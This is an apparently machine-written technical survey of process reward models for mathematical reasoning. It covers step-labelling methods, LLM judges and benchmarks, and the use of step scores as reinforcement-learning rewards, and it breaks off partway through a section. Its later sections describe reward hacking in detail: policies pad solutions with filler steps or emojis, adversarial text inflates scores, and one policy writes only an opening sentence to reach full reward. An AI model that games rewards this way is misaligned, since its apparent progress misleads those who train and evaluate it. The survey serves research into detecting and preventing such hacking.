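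The reply is reasonable when the user wants only a short answer, nobody will rely on the working, and the PRM has been shown to beat majority voting on similar questions. The last condition can be hard to meet. With 64 solutions per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, majority voting solved an average of 56.3% of problems on six benchmarks. Math-Shepherd's released PRM solved 51.4%, and even the PRM trained on human labels solved only 55.2%. A reward model helps more when the generator is weak. The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but its advantage shrank with larger generators.

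How well a reward model selects final answers is a poor guide to how well it works in other uses. A proof has no short result to compare or vote on, so the reasoning itself has to be judged. A false step can mislead a student or an engineer who reads the working, even if the last line is right. Anyone repairing a solution also needs to know where it went wrong.

In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of language models flagged defects in 877 solutions to AIME 2026 problems, and the model that wrote the solutions tried again. When it was given only the positions of the defects, 71.2% of its new attempts were correct. Adding a description of each defect and its severity raised this to 76.2%. An ordinary PRM can supply the positions but not the descriptions, and if it flags the wrong step, the model retries with incorrect information.

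In step-by-step search, the scorer has to compare unfinished solutions, so it can't rely on a familiar answer. But a value estimate can identify a correct step that doesn't lead to a solution, which is why BiRM includes one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of score. A low ProcessBench score therefore doesn't rule out using a PRM trained on sampled labels for search.

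The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that choosing right answers and detecting wrong steps are different abilities, and that researchers should report both.

### Harder benchmarks since 2025

The solutions in ProcessBench come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and most of its questions have a single short answer. Several newer benchmarks test other things. *PRMBench* (2025), for example, covers redundant steps and missed conditions as well as plain errors, but it uses errors that a language model inserted into correct solutions.

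*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses natural errors by much stronger models. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads. Most of the solutions answer open-ended questions. Annotators spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier mistake, which is stricter than the usual practice of ignoring everything after the first error.

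One of the tasks is the same as in ProcessBench, with the same scoring, so the results are fairly comparable.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |

GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 69.7 on the Hard2Verify task. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. They did not test Math-Shepherd's PRM, but its results on ProcessBench's olympiad sets give little reason to expect a good score.

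PRMs trained on other kinds of labels also approve too many steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that several kinds of PRM often give high scores to plausible wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data with more correct steps than wrong ones, and gives the human-labelled PRM800K as an example.

Newer PRMs have improved on ProcessBench mostly by writing out an analysis before each verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that also reads the steps after the one it is judging and its own verdicts on earlier steps. The 14-billion-parameter version scores 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench, compared with 31.5 and 47.0 for Math-Shepherd's PRM. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 not specially trained for this task, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds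 that annotated steps remain particularly important for ProcessBench. In its experiments, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are inferred rather than annotated, had a very low F1.

### General reasoning models as judges

By 2026, the strongest error detectors were general reasoning models given a suitable prompt. Wang, Singh and colleagues had several of them mark the steps in Hard2Verify and scored them by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on wrong steps and on correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5, while open-weight models ranged from about 50 to 70. In Pandit and colleagues' original tests, the best PRM scored 60.3 on the same task.

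Using several judges can make up for each one being weaker. Three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with a procedure for settling their disagreements, beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of Opus's cost. Most of the gain came from detecting errors that a single judge had missed.

Judges still accept many flawed proofs in more advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. When judges also had to give a sound reason for their verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest at 65.1, followed by GPT-5.5 at 64.9. Experts had examined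 each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from repairable ones, because the first error in a long proof is often trivial. That is a fair criticism of ProcessBench, which treats a minor first error and a fatal one alike.

Length is another difficulty. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify with an ordinary prompt. On research papers, which are longer and harder, it found significantly fewer errors with an ordinary prompt than with the more structured method from *Pseudo-Formalization*.

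The balance between missed errors and false alarms also matters in practice. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measures how many invalid proofs a judge can remove while losing at most a set share of the valid ones. On Hard2Verify, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and a limit of 5%, a single judgement removed 54.4% of the invalid proofs, voting removed 69.2%, and the paper's method, OSVerify, removed 84.7%. When no valid proofs could be lost, a single judgement removed no invalid proofs.

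A general language model can also select answers when prompted. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used one to choose among several solutions, which raised accuracy by 18.5 points on AIME and 21.3 on HMMT, another competition. These gains are over the generator's unaided accuracy, so they don't show how much the prompted model adds beyond majority voting.

Finding errors outside mathematics remains hard even for recent models. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests step-by-step judgements of tool-using agents, and *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether judges can identify the step that caused an agent's run to fail. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45.2% of the failed runs in CatchBench. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

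## Correcting and filtering the labels

Sampling and judging tend to make opposite errors. On OlympiadBench, the PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on sampled labels rejected most correct solutions, while the one they trained on a judge's labels accepted nearly all correct solutions but located only 24.7% of the errors in flawed ones. Several correction methods therefore combine sampled labels with a language model's judgments of the steps. Others use the completer's success rate on each question, the PRM's own scores, or the worked solutions that some datasets include.

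### Keeping solutions on which two labellers agree

Consensus filtering, the method of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, compares hard labels from eight completions per step with the verdict of the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A solution stays in the training set only if both mark the same step as the first error or neither marks an error.

The baker's solution would fail this test because its hard labels put the first error at step 5, while a competent judge would put it at step 4. The filter discards the whole solution without resolving the disagreement.

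Filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on them did clearly better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the sampled labels (40.1) and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels (46.5). So on this dataset, filtering reduced the amount of training data but did not beat the judge alone, and it required running both labellers on all 860,000 solutions.

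The Qwen team's released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has a much higher F1 of 73.5. Its training data started from about 500,000 questions, with six to eight solutions each from models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Later papers variously report that 344,000, 1.5 million or 1.8 million solutions survived the filter. In the team's comparison of hard and soft labels, the unfiltered data gave a score of 40.2. If the released model used the 1.5 million filtered examples from that comparison, filtering may account for as much as 33 points at this scale, compared with about 6 on the smaller dataset. The experiments don't show why the two gains would differ so much.

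The released PRM also outperforms its judge, which scored 61.2. This may be because checking the judge's labels against sampling removes mistakes that the PRM would otherwise copy. That explanation is a guess, since training on many examples can also average out a labeller's random errors.

### Discounting completions that revise the step

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed keeping every solution but changing which completions count. A language model reads each successful completion and decides whether it explicitly revises the step that the label is for. If it does, the completion counts as a failure. Write $c_{t,j} = 1$ if completion $j$ from step $t$ revises that step, and 0 otherwise. The corrected hard label is

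$$\tilde z_t = \max_j \; \mathbb{1}[a_{t,j} = a^*]\,(1 - c_{t,j})$$

In the baker's problem, the only successful completion from step 4 recalculated 26 as 24. That completion no longer counts, so step 4 correctly gets a 0.

Noticing an explicit correction is easier than checking the mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the main completer, was an adequate judge. Using it raised the generated labels' agreement with PRM800K's human labels from 61.0% to 68.2% when the same model was also the completer, and from 66.5% to 69.3% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the completer. The highest agreement for any completer was 71.0%, with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

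After correction, about three in ten labels still disagree with the human ones. The method misses lucky guesses, errors that cancel out and unproved assumptions, because the completion doesn't revise anything then. It also only changes 1s to 0s, so a correct step keeps its false 0 if the completer failed to reach the right answer from it.

### Replacing the labels that the reward model disputes

To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels, score all the training steps with it, and replace the labels that differ most from its scores. If $r_t^{(k)}$ is the PRM's score in round $k$ and $\delta$ is a threshold, the next label is

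$$\tilde z_t^{(k+1)} = \begin{cases} r_t^{(k)} & \text{if } \left|r_t^{(k)} - \tilde z_t^{(k)}\right| > \delta \\ \tilde z_t^{(k)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a step's score is 0.8, a label of 0 changes to 0.8, while a label of 1 stays at 1. The researchers then train a new PRM and repeat the process, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

Both repairs were tested on the same 128,000 solutions, which contain about a million steps. The ProcessBench F1 was 30.4 with ordinary sampled labels, 44.3 after the reflection-aware correction and 57.4 after iterative training. (The 44.3 may be slightly low, since recalculating it from the paper's accuracies gives about 47.) Because the solutions and the base model stayed the same, these gains are good evidence that the repairs improve error detection.

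They helped less with choosing answers. The three PRMs chose a correct solution from eight by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 71.5%, 74.7% and 75.9% of problems, compared with 75.8% for majority voting.

### SCAN: using the completer's own success rate

SCAN, the method of Ding and colleagues, needs no judge. It builds on their finding that sampled labels are most accurate for questions the completer usually solves. They call the completer's success rate on a question its self-confidence:

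$$SC(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the final answers of solutions that the completer writes from scratch. The method has four steps:

1. A small model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each question, which gives an estimate of $SC(q)$.
2. For questions with high self-confidence, solutions that reach the reference answer become positive examples without further checks.
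3. For wrong solutions to those questions, the same model samples eight completions from each step in turn, stopping at the first step where all eight fail.
4. The labels just before that step become soft, because the first 0 usually comes slightly too late.

If the first 0 falls at step $f$ and $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful completions from step $t$, the training label up to step $f$ is

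$$z_t = \begin{cases} \min\left(\hat p_t / SC(q),\, 1\right) & \text{if } f - t \le 2 \\ \mathbb{1}[\hat p_t > 0] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the self-confidence is 0.75, three of eight completions succeed from step 4, one of eight succeeds from step 5, and the first 0 is at step 6. Steps 4 and 5 then get labels of 0.5 and 0.17, while the first three steps keep a label of 1. If the real error is at step 5, a label of 0.17 is much less harmful than a label of 1. Dividing each success rate by the self-confidence also makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable. EpicPRM similarly divides by the value of the bare question.

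A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the first dataset, 101,000 examples based on MATH questions. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on it scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Adding 97,000 examples from two other models raised the score to 59.1. Generating the full dataset took 374.5 GPU-hours.

Ding and colleagues report an improvement of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1. This figure overstates what the denoising adds, because 19.9 is the base model's score when prompted to judge steps, before any PRM training. In a fairer test, they combined sampled labels with the judgements of a larger model, QwQ-32B, and trained on 100,000 examples. The F1 was 52.5 with ordinary sampled labels and 60.8 with SCAN's.

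They also found that adding synthetic mathematics questions made the PRM significantly worse. They suspected that many of these questions were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers, which the completer cannot fix by denoising.

### Reward models that write out a check

A generative PRM writes an analysis of a step before giving its verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes, this step is correct". It can average the scores from several analyses of the same step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) shows that making the model write longer analyses is another way to use more computation on a check. The training data must include example analyses, which usually come from a stronger model.

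Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, first changed how they computed the sampled labels. They wanted a positive label to mean that a step was useful as well as correct, so they divided its success rate by that of the previous step:

$$P_t = \frac{\hat p_t}{\hat p_{t-1}}$$

Here $\hat p_0$ is the success rate from the question alone. A step is labeled 1 if this relative progress is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. In the baker's problem, the success rates after the first four steps were 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.125. If $\hat p_0$ is 0.9, the ratios of each rate to the one before it are 0.97, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.20, so step 4 is correctly the first step labeled 0.

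The ratio of two estimated success rates is noisy, even with the 32 to 128 completions per step that Zhao and colleagues used, with the most for the hardest questions. For example, if a correct step leaves the true success rate unchanged at 0.5, the ratio measured from 64 completions before the step and 64 after it will fall below 0.8 about 11% of the time.

QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a Python script to test it, and saw the script's output before giving its verdict. The researchers kept a solution only if QwQ-32B agreed with the relative-progress labels at every step. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, all based on MATH questions.

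The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one analysis per step and 80.5 with eight. A PRM trained on the same data to answer yes or no without an analysis scored 60.0, so most of the gain comes from writing the analysis. With eight analyses per step, running code in addition to written reasoning raised GenPRM's score only from 79.3 to 80.5.

Relative-progress labels also made only a small difference. GenPRM scored 75.2 with them and 73.2 with ordinary hard labels. The 75.2 used a threshold of 0.8, which was the best of four values on the benchmark itself. Thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave 73.5, 73.5 and 72.3. The gain on new data may therefore be smaller.

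She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, started from human labels instead. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four analyses of each example from PRM800K, and they kept those whose verdict matched the human label. After fine-tuning on these, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.2 on ProcessBench with ten analyses per step. The researchers then used DPO to make analyses with correct verdicts more likely than analyses with wrong ones, which raised the score to 70.4. An ordinary PRM with the same base model and human labels scored 56.5. (The R-PRM paper prints 58.5 for this average, but the four scores beside it average 56.5.)

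R-PRM therefore makes better use of human labels but doesn't correct sampled ones. Its results also show how much a PRM's form affects its performance, so comparing labelling methods is risky when one PRM writes analyses and the other doesn't.

Written checks are also slow. Ding and colleagues found that their PRM scored 44 solutions per second, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used as a judge scored 0.5. GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter version starts from the same reasoning model, so its speed is probably similar.

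### Labelling against a worked solution

Sampling doesn't use the worked solutions in GSM8K and MATH. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) gives a language model the worked solution alongside the solution to be labeled. For each step, the model identifies the relevant steps of the worked solution, explains how the step compares with them and marks it right or wrong. One step can correspond to several in the worked solution, which older matching methods didn't allow. The model labels the whole solution in a single pass, guided by five examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

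On small hand-labelled samples, SPARE and sampling were about equally accurate. SPARE labelled 87.5% of steps correctly on GSM8K and 76.2% on MATH, compared with 87.3% and 76.4% for sampling. On MATH, SPARE processed 2.3 times fewer tokens than sampling.

SPARE and sampling made different errors. Where a MATH step matched a single reference step, SPARE recognised 84% of the correct steps and 70% of the wrong ones, while sampling recognised 67% of the correct steps and 85% of the wrong ones. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

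PRMs trained on SPARE's labels were poor at finding errors. The better one, with 3 billion parameters, scored 27.1, 19.6 and 23.9 on the three harder ProcessBench sets. It accepted at least 83% of the correct solutions in each set but located at most 16% of the errors. These results are consistent with SPARE labelling too many wrong steps as correct, although the small base model may also have contributed.

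### Human labels and stronger models

The table shows what each method needs beyond questions and reference answers. The PRMs differ in their training solutions and base models as well as their labels, so the scores can't be used to rank the labels.

| Method | Human step labels | Stronger model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus filtering, released 7B model | no | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 73.5 |
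| Reflection-aware correction and iterative training | no | no, the judge has 7B parameters | 57.4 |
| SCAN, larger dataset | no | no | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-7B, one analysis per step | no | QwQ-32B | 75.2 |
| R-PRM, ten analyses per step | PRM800K | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.4 |
| SPARE, 3B model | a few handwritten examples | no, but needs worked solutions | 23.5 (three harder sets) |

The three methods that score above 70 all use a judge or writer with at least 32 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues argue that such methods mainly transfer the larger model's ability to find errors to a smaller PRM.

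A large model that solves problems well is not necessarily a good judge of solution steps. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics, scored 45.5 on ProcessBench when prompted to judge steps, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2. Both accepted most correct solutions, and their main weakness was missing errors.

### Mistakes that both labellers share

Consensus filtering can't remove a mistake that sampling and the judge both make. Suppose sampling finds the right position for the first error in a share $a$ of solutions and the judge in a share $b$, independently. When both are wrong, they choose the same position with probability $s$. Among the solutions that survive the filter, the share with correct labels is

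$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)\,s}$$

With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$, this is 88%. With $s = 1$ it is 60%, no better than using the judge alone. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the two labellers made the same mistake. Their judge and completers both came from the Qwen family, so shared mistakes are plausible, but this is an inference.

The filter has a more predictable weakness with flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Sampling usually finds no error in them. If the judge finds one, the labellers disagree and the filter removes the solution. If the judge also misses it, the solution enters the training set with every step labelled correct. Either way, the training set rarely contains such errors labelled as errors.

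A rough calculation suggests that many solutions with right answers but wrong steps pass the filter. In the ProcessBench data, 32% of the OlympiadBench solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. On that set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as the judge, accepts 92.6% of correct solutions and locates 38.7% of errors. If sampling approved every solution with a right answer and the judge had these rates, filtering would reduce the flawed share only from 32% to about 24%. The share may be lower, because a flawed solution is also removed when the judge flags a step other than the one with the error.

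The released PRMs still miss many errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Excluding GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter version failed to locate the error in 44% of such solutions in ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter version in 34%. Both do much better than PRMs trained on unfiltered sampled labels, so the filter doesn't prevent a PRM from learning to recognise these errors. The misses may come from shared mistakes in the labels or from the limits of the models.

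SCAN has the same weakness, since it treats every step as correct when a solution reaches the right answer to an easy question. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this. In a check of 60 ProcessBench examples, their PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. GenPRM's scripts offer some independent evidence, but a script can check arithmetic more easily than it can detect a missing justification. The script can also repeat a misunderstanding by the model that wrote it.

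### Whether filtering removes the hardest cases

Sampled labels are least accurate on hard questions, so consensus filtering, which removes disagreements, probably removes a larger share of hard questions than easy ones. This is an inference, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues do not compare the difficulty of the solutions they kept and discarded. The other two methods select questions explicitly. SCAN keeps only questions with high self-confidence. GenPRM drops a question if 2,048 attempts produce no correct solution, or no wrong one, so it removes only the hardest and easiest questions.

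This selection also makes denoising look more effective. Ding and colleagues estimated that SCAN reduced the share of ProcessBench solutions with wrong labels from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer. Some of that reduction must come from leaving out the questions where that model's labels were worst.

There is only weak evidence that losing hard cases harms the resulting PRM. GenPRM, trained only on MATH questions, scored 72.2 on OlympiadBench and 69.8 on Omni-MATH. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels accepted 85.5% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, about twice as many as the PRM trained on unfiltered labels.

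The PRM trained on SCAN's larger dataset accepted only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels, even though the SCAN PRM had a higher overall F1. A lack of hard examples with reliable positive labels could explain this, but PRMs trained on unfiltered sampled labels reject just as many correct solutions, so SCAN's selection may have failed to fix an existing problem rather than caused a new one.

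### Whether a model confirms its own errors

Iterative training replaces labels with the PRM's own scores, so it can only correct errors that the PRM hasn't learned. Xie and colleagues justify it by arguing that few labels are wrong after the reflection-aware correction, so when the PRM's score differs sharply from a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. But in their comparison with PRM800K, about 30% of the corrected labels still differed from the human ones.

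To see how the method could go wrong, suppose a certain kind of step is labeled 1 in 75% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the PRM can't tell these cases apart, so it scores them all at 0.75. With $\delta = 0.3$, every 0 becomes 0.75 and every 1 stays the same, which raises the average label to 0.94. By the end of the third round, the average is 0.98. This removes false negatives if the steps are correct, but it erases most of the evidence against them if they are unproved assumptions that usually lead to the right answer.

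The ProcessBench results suggest that the first effect outweighed the second in practice. Experts located the benchmark's errors independently of the PRM, and the share of MATH errors that the PRM located rose from 41.9% to 55.2% during iterative training. The share of correct OlympiadBench solutions that it accepted barely changed, going from 61.2% to 60.5%, although the method was meant particularly to reduce false negatives.

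The main experiments do not include a model trained for the same number of rounds on unchanged labels, which would separate the effect of the new labels from that of extra training. They also do not compare the replaced labels with human ones, so they do not directly measure how many changes were corrections or how often the PRM confirmed its own mistakes.

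## Using the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

When a PRM selects answers, its scores affect only which existing solution is chosen. In reinforcement learning, the scores also change what the policy writes over hundreds or thousands of updates, so a fault that rarely matters for selection can eventually dominate training.

### From step scores to rewards

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning, each solution earns a single reward at the end, equal to its outcome label $y$. A PRM adds a reward $r_t$ after every step. The training algorithm credits each step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of a solution with $T$ steps:

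$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of other solutions to the same question, and uses the difference as the step's advantage. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, and add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model.)

The reward $r_t$ can be the PRM's raw score for the step or the change in score since the previous step, and the two lead to very different training. Suppose first that the scores are exact values. Write $V_t$ for the value after step $t$ and $V_0$ for the value of the question alone. After the last step, $V_T = y$. If each reward is the change in value, $r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$, the total is

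$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0 = y - V_0$$

When the step rewards are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the outcome reward minus $V_0$. Because $V_0$ depends only on the question, solutions to the same question rank the same as they would by outcome reward. Exact values therefore add no new reward, but they divide the outcome among the steps that raised or lowered the chance of success.

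The same cancellation makes the return from step $t$ equal to $y - V_{t-1}$. Since $V_{t-1}$ depends only on text before the step, it works as a baseline, which can make training less noisy but doesn't change the average direction of the updates. This holds even if the scores are wrong or describe a completer other than the policy, as long as the last reward is computed from the checked outcome. If the last reward comes from the PRM instead, the total is the PRM's final score minus its starting score, and the policy can increase its reward by raising the final score without getting the answer right.

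Reinforcement-learning researchers have known the general version of this result since 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. Zhang, Shan and colleagues use it to derive the rewards for their conditional reward model.

### Why summing raw scores pays for extra steps

The wrong solution to the baker's problem had soft labels of 0.875, 0.75, 0.625, 0.125 and 0. If these are the exact values and the value of the question alone is 0.9, the steps change the value by −0.025, −0.125, −0.125, −0.5 and −0.125, so the subtraction error in step 4 gets the largest penalty. The table compares this solution with a correct one in three steps, and with a padded version that states the first step twice, which doesn't change the value.

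| Solution | Values after each step | Sum of raw scores | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 0.9, 0.95, 1 | 2.85 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, five steps | 0.875, 0.75, 0.625, 0.125, 0 | 2.375 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, first step repeated | 0.875, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625, 0.125, 0 | 3.25 | −0.9 |

If the raw scores are used as rewards, repeating one line is enough to give the wrong solution a higher total reward than the correct one, even though every score is accurate. Scores for step correctness have the same problem, because a true but useless statement is still correct. If each step is instead rewarded for the change in value it produces, repeating a line adds no reward.

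### Math-Shepherd's early result

Math-Shepherd reports one of the first experiments in training a policy on sampled step labels. It used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and gave a reward at the end of every step. The reward models were built on Mistral-7B, and the policies were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, already fine-tuned on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem.

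| Further training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The PRM gave the best result in every column. With Mistral-7B, the ORM achieved about three fifths of the PRM's improvement, so the step scores account for roughly the other two fifths. However, the ORM only predicts whether an answer is right. The reference answers were available to check this exactly, but the experiment did not include a policy trained with those checks.

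In a further test, PPO training improved majority voting more than selection by PRM score, which was a sign of trouble. The researchers sampled 256 solutions from Mistral-7B for each of 500 MATH problems, before and after the training. Majority voting rose from 35.1% to 42.3% of problems solved, overtaking selection by PRM score, which rose from 37.3% to 41.1%.

The researchers suggested that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. Training may also have made the policy's wrong solutions score higher with the PRM. The ORM, which had not supplied the rewards, also fell behind voting (41.3%), which fits the researchers' explanation somewhat better. The gap between the PRM and voting is only about six problems, and on GSM8K the PRM stayed ahead by a point.

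### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that using raw scores from a PRM trained on sampled labels quickly leads to reward hacking. They followed Math-Shepherd's labelling recipe and added the PRM's scores to a reward for a correct final answer. A correct answer was worth five points and each step up to one, so six padding steps scoring 0.9 each would add 5.4 points, more than a correct answer would.

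During training, the solutions came to include many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution earned a return of 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps. The PRM scored some of the filler steps as low as 0.12, but the return is the sum of the step scores, so any step with a positive score increases it.

The researchers tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

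$$r_t = \min(s_t - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $s_t$ is the PRM's score. Steps above the threshold earn nothing, and only low-scoring steps matter. The other repair, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus that of the next step. These rewards also telescope, so the return from a step is that step's score plus the outcome reward, however many steps follow. Delta has the opposite sign from a change in value. It credits a step with the level reached, where the change in value credits it with the improvement.

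The table gives accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which solved 24.9% before training.

| Reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answer only | 30.58 |
| Checked answer and ORM | 30.57 |
| Checked answer and raw PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.16 |
| Checked answer and clipped PRM scores | 30.30 |
| Checked answer and Delta | 30.68 |
| Checked answer, clipping and Delta | 31.44 |

Training with raw step scores left the model much worse than before, and both clipping and Delta prevented this. But the repaired scores added little when combined with a reward for correct final answers. Across six models, using clipping and Delta together changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the final-answer reward alone. The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference, presumably because a program that checks the final answer already judges correctness better.

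Penalising length was not enough to stop padding. Gao and colleagues added repeated or meaningless steps to a sample solution and recalculated its reward. Whether they subtracted a fixed penalty for each step or divided the scores by the number of steps, some padded versions still received a higher reward than the original.

The same divergence appears in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text at once instead of adding one token at a time. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) reports that with a pretrained PRM as the reward, the PRM's score rose steadily while accuracy on MATH fell.

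### Reward Under Attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests when the scores of open PRMs stop tracking good reasoning by putting the models under increasing pressure. The models are Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The Qwen model was trained on sampled labels filtered by a judge. The Skywork models estimate the probability of success, which is what sampled labels measure, but the paper does not describe how Skywork's developers made their labels.

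The mildest test used edited solutions from ProcessBench. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution changed the average score by at most 0.04. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.78 but the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.07, so its scores depended little on the question. The paper is inconsistent about another test, which paired a solution with an unrelated question. Its text describes the Skywork model as better at detecting the mismatch, but the Qwen model's average dropped more.

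In a stronger test, the researchers used an optimizer with access to the PRM's internals to search for text that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. They then added the text to eight other solutions. The average score of these rose from 0.31 to 0.92 with the small Skywork model and from 0.32 to at most 0.39 with the larger one. It did not rise meaningfully with the Qwen model.

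The Qwen PRM resisted this search but still failed as a reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only PRM scores as rewards. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero, because the policy wrote only an opening sentence saying it would work step by step. The Qwen PRM was trained to find the first error in a solution, and that opening sentence contains no error.

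To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, the researchers used a language model to reword its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so by this measure style accounts for $0.169/0.395 = 43\%$ of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but better reasoning can't explain most of it, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

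This experiment is more a severe test than a typical case, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solves an AIME problem. It therefore produced few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce. The results show how far scores can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but not how often this would happen on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

### Crediting only the worst step

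Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed much of the hacking on the sum. When a PRM selects answers, a common rule scores each solution by its lowest step score, but training with the same PRM usually adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_T) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

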